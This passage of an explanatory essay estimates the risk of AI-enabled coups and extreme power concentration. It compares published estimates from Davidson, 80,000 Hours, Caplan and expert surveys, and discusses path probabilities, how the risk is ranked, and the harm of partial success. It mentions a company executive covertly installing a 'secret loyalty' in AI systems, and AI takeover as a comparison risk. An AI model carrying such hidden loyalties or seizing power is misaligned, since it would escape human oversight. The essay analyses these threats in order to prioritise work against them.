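The chain rule gives the probability that one attempt along one path succeeds, but there could be many attempts. If five usurpers each had an independent 3.1% chance of gaining total control, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 15%.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. If five usurpers in the AI example each had an independent 12.6% chance, there would be a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all live in the same world, which either has AI that makes every step easy for whoever attempts it or doesn't, the chance is only 24%. With such AI, the first attempt would probably have worked anyway, so the other four add little. Without it, they almost never succeed. A common cause therefore makes a single long path more likely to succeed, but makes additional attempts matter less. Usurpers may also stop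 one another, which would reduce the total further.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, points out that people can exaggerate a risk by listing many ways it could happen, just as they can understate it by listing many stages it must pass through. A writer who gives ten routes 5% each and adds them up reaches 50% without showing that any of them is plausible.

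One route can also make another easier. Hadshar thinks 80,000 Hours readers should worry most about combinations of power grabs, concentrated wealth and interference with people's understanding of events. Seizing a leading company makes it easier to get rich and control information, and both make it easier to seize a government. Someone who estimated each route's probability by assuming that the others hadn't happened would miss this. Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities applies to routes as well as stages.

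### What people have estimated

Few people have published estimates, and most of those estimates are for something other than total concentration. Davidson gave a figure for a coup in one country in his August 2025 interview with Filan. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare estimates the chance of a totalitarian regime that dominates the world indefinitely, and quotes an older estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey with a question about democracies becoming authoritarian. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, asked about catastrophes caused by the centralisation of power.

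| Source | Date | Outcome | Estimate | Method | Covers control beyond one state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, to Filan | August 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 10% | Rough personal judgement | No |
| 80,000 Hours | 2024 | Stable totalitarianism, over roughly a century | Below 1% | Multiplying steps | Yes |
| Caplan | 2008 | A totalitarian world government that begins within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% | Personal judgement | Yes |
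| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% | Median answer of an expert panel | No |
| *Prioritizing Risks from AI* | Late 2025 | Centralised power causes a catastrophe by 2030, despite practical safeguards | More than 10% | Three rounds of expert survey | Not necessarily |

Davidson called his own estimate of 10% "very made up". He thought a couple of the necessary steps were less than 50% likely, such as a company executive deciding to do something as outrageous as installing a secret loyalty, and the plan then working. Two steps at 40% each would give 16%, so his 10% was only a rough impression. While talking it through, he began to think it should be higher, because either a company or the government could carry out the coup. If each had an independent 16% chance, the total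 would be 29%. Dividing up the problem differently could therefore nearly triple the estimate without any new evidence.

He thinks an executive coup is a very large risk in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, whose leaders have completed perhaps half the steps or more. He didn't give a number for this risk.

Clare comes closest to calculating the risk of the whole path. For stable totalitarianism to ruin humanity's future, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Clare puts the overall risk below 1%. He gives a dictator a 5% chance of succeeding if AI makes this possible and the dictator tries, which implies less than a 20% chance that it becomes possible and someone tries. He is very unsure about these numbers, and they are low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist.

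*David Althaus's Shortform* gives the result of Clare's calculation as about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks the chance that a totalitarian regime controls a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future is considerably higher, though he gives no figure and says he hasn't thought about it much. He suggests that they may disagree about Clare's claim that most other countries have strong reasons to work against a totalitarian superpower. History gives Althaus some support, since states with strong reasons to unite against a conqueror have often failed to do so.

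Caplan's 5% estimate covers a thousand years. If the risk were the same in every century, it would be about 0.5% per century, which is compatible with Clare's much lower estimate. But constant risk is a poor assumption for anyone who thinks AI will make this century unusual.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia. The estimate rose only for a scenario in which AI matches or beats the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These forecasts are better evidence about the first part of the path to total control than about the last, because democracies can become authoritarian without a coup and two new autocracies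 would probably have different rulers.

*Prioritizing Risks from AI* counts financial losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. That is a low threshold, less than 0.1% of a year's world output, so its experts could expect centralised power to cause one while thinking total concentration almost impossible. However, they found the risk unusually hard to reduce. One of them, quoted on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to benefit from it, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means alone.

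Hadshar gives no probability of extreme concentration. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, she describes the chance as "high enough to be very concerning" but "far from guaranteed". When Qureshi asked her how likely the effects were to be irreversible, she gave reasons why AI could make a regime last longer, such as the absence of foreign rivals, but again no number. Leaving out numbers seems reasonable when, as she says, researchers don't yet agree on which routes matter most.

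The most useful missing number is the chance that someone who had used AI to seize the American government would go on to control the world. Davidson wrote in Forethought's forum announcement that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in the country leading in superhuman AI, but he hasn't said how likely this would be to work. If his 10% estimate for a coup is right, the risk of total concentration by this route is 0.5% if the rest of the path has a 5% chance, and 5% if it has a 50% chance. People who agree about the risk of a coup could therefore still disagree by a factor of ten about the risk of total concentration.

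Even large surveys may not settle this, because the wording of a question can change the answer a lot. In one survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give even odds to the full automation of labour until 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, it is hard to see why the dates should be 69 years apart.

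### Ranking the risk

A risk can be important even if it is fairly unlikely. Davidson told Filan that AI-enabled coups were "maybe second behind AI takeover" (AI systems seizing power for themselves) in importance. He gives both roughly the same probability, but thinks additional work on coups is more valuable because fewer people work on them. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile*, whose team funds people to work in this area, went further and considered the risk of extreme power concentration equal to or greater than the risk of AI takeover.

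Davidson also ranked coups above terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he hadn't compared the two in depth. Many people want more power, and some of them will control powerful AI by default, whereas very few people want to kill everyone, and almost everyone with power has a reason to stop those who do. He also found it easier to imagine a coup having permanent effects than a biological attack killing everyone.

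80,000 Hours ranks stable totalitarianism below its highest priorities because getting there "involves multiple unlikely steps". Yet it gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating, even though that path is also long. These ratings are less inconsistent than they look because the two outcomes are defined differently. Stable totalitarianism requires a brutally repressive regime that lasts indefinitely, while extreme power concentration, as Hadshar defines it, could be temporary, could leave most people rich, and could come about without a power grab.

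### Harm along the way

A usurper can do terrible damage without coming close to controlling the world. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and killed about a quarter of its people. 80,000 Hours estimates that totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century.

Partial success can therefore account for much of the expected harm. In the coin-toss example, the usurper has a 3.1% chance of completing all five steps and a 47% chance of completing at least one but not all of them. If getting stuck partway is on average a tenth as bad as total control, it contributes about 1.5 times as much expected harm. If it is a thousandth as bad, perhaps because total control would last for millions of years, it contributes about 1.5% as much.

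How much the length of the path matters depends partly on values. Davidson described two ways of looking at a coup in a less powerful country. Someone who cares mainly about who controls the stars in the very long term might not worry much, because the new dictator would be unlikely to get a large share of them. But anyone who cares about the people living there would consider it a disaster, even if the dictator had little influence abroad.

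A dictator might also stay in power permanently without conquering anyone. Davidson thinks the ruler of a weaker country might secure the regime through a deal with a stronger one, such as the United States. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggested that AI systems might one day enforce agreements forever, although she isn't sure this will be possible. Several dictators could then divide up the world's resources and promise to leave one another alone. By her definition the path would still be incomplete, because no one group would make all the important decisions. But the people under those dictators could no longer hope for a rival state to defeat them.
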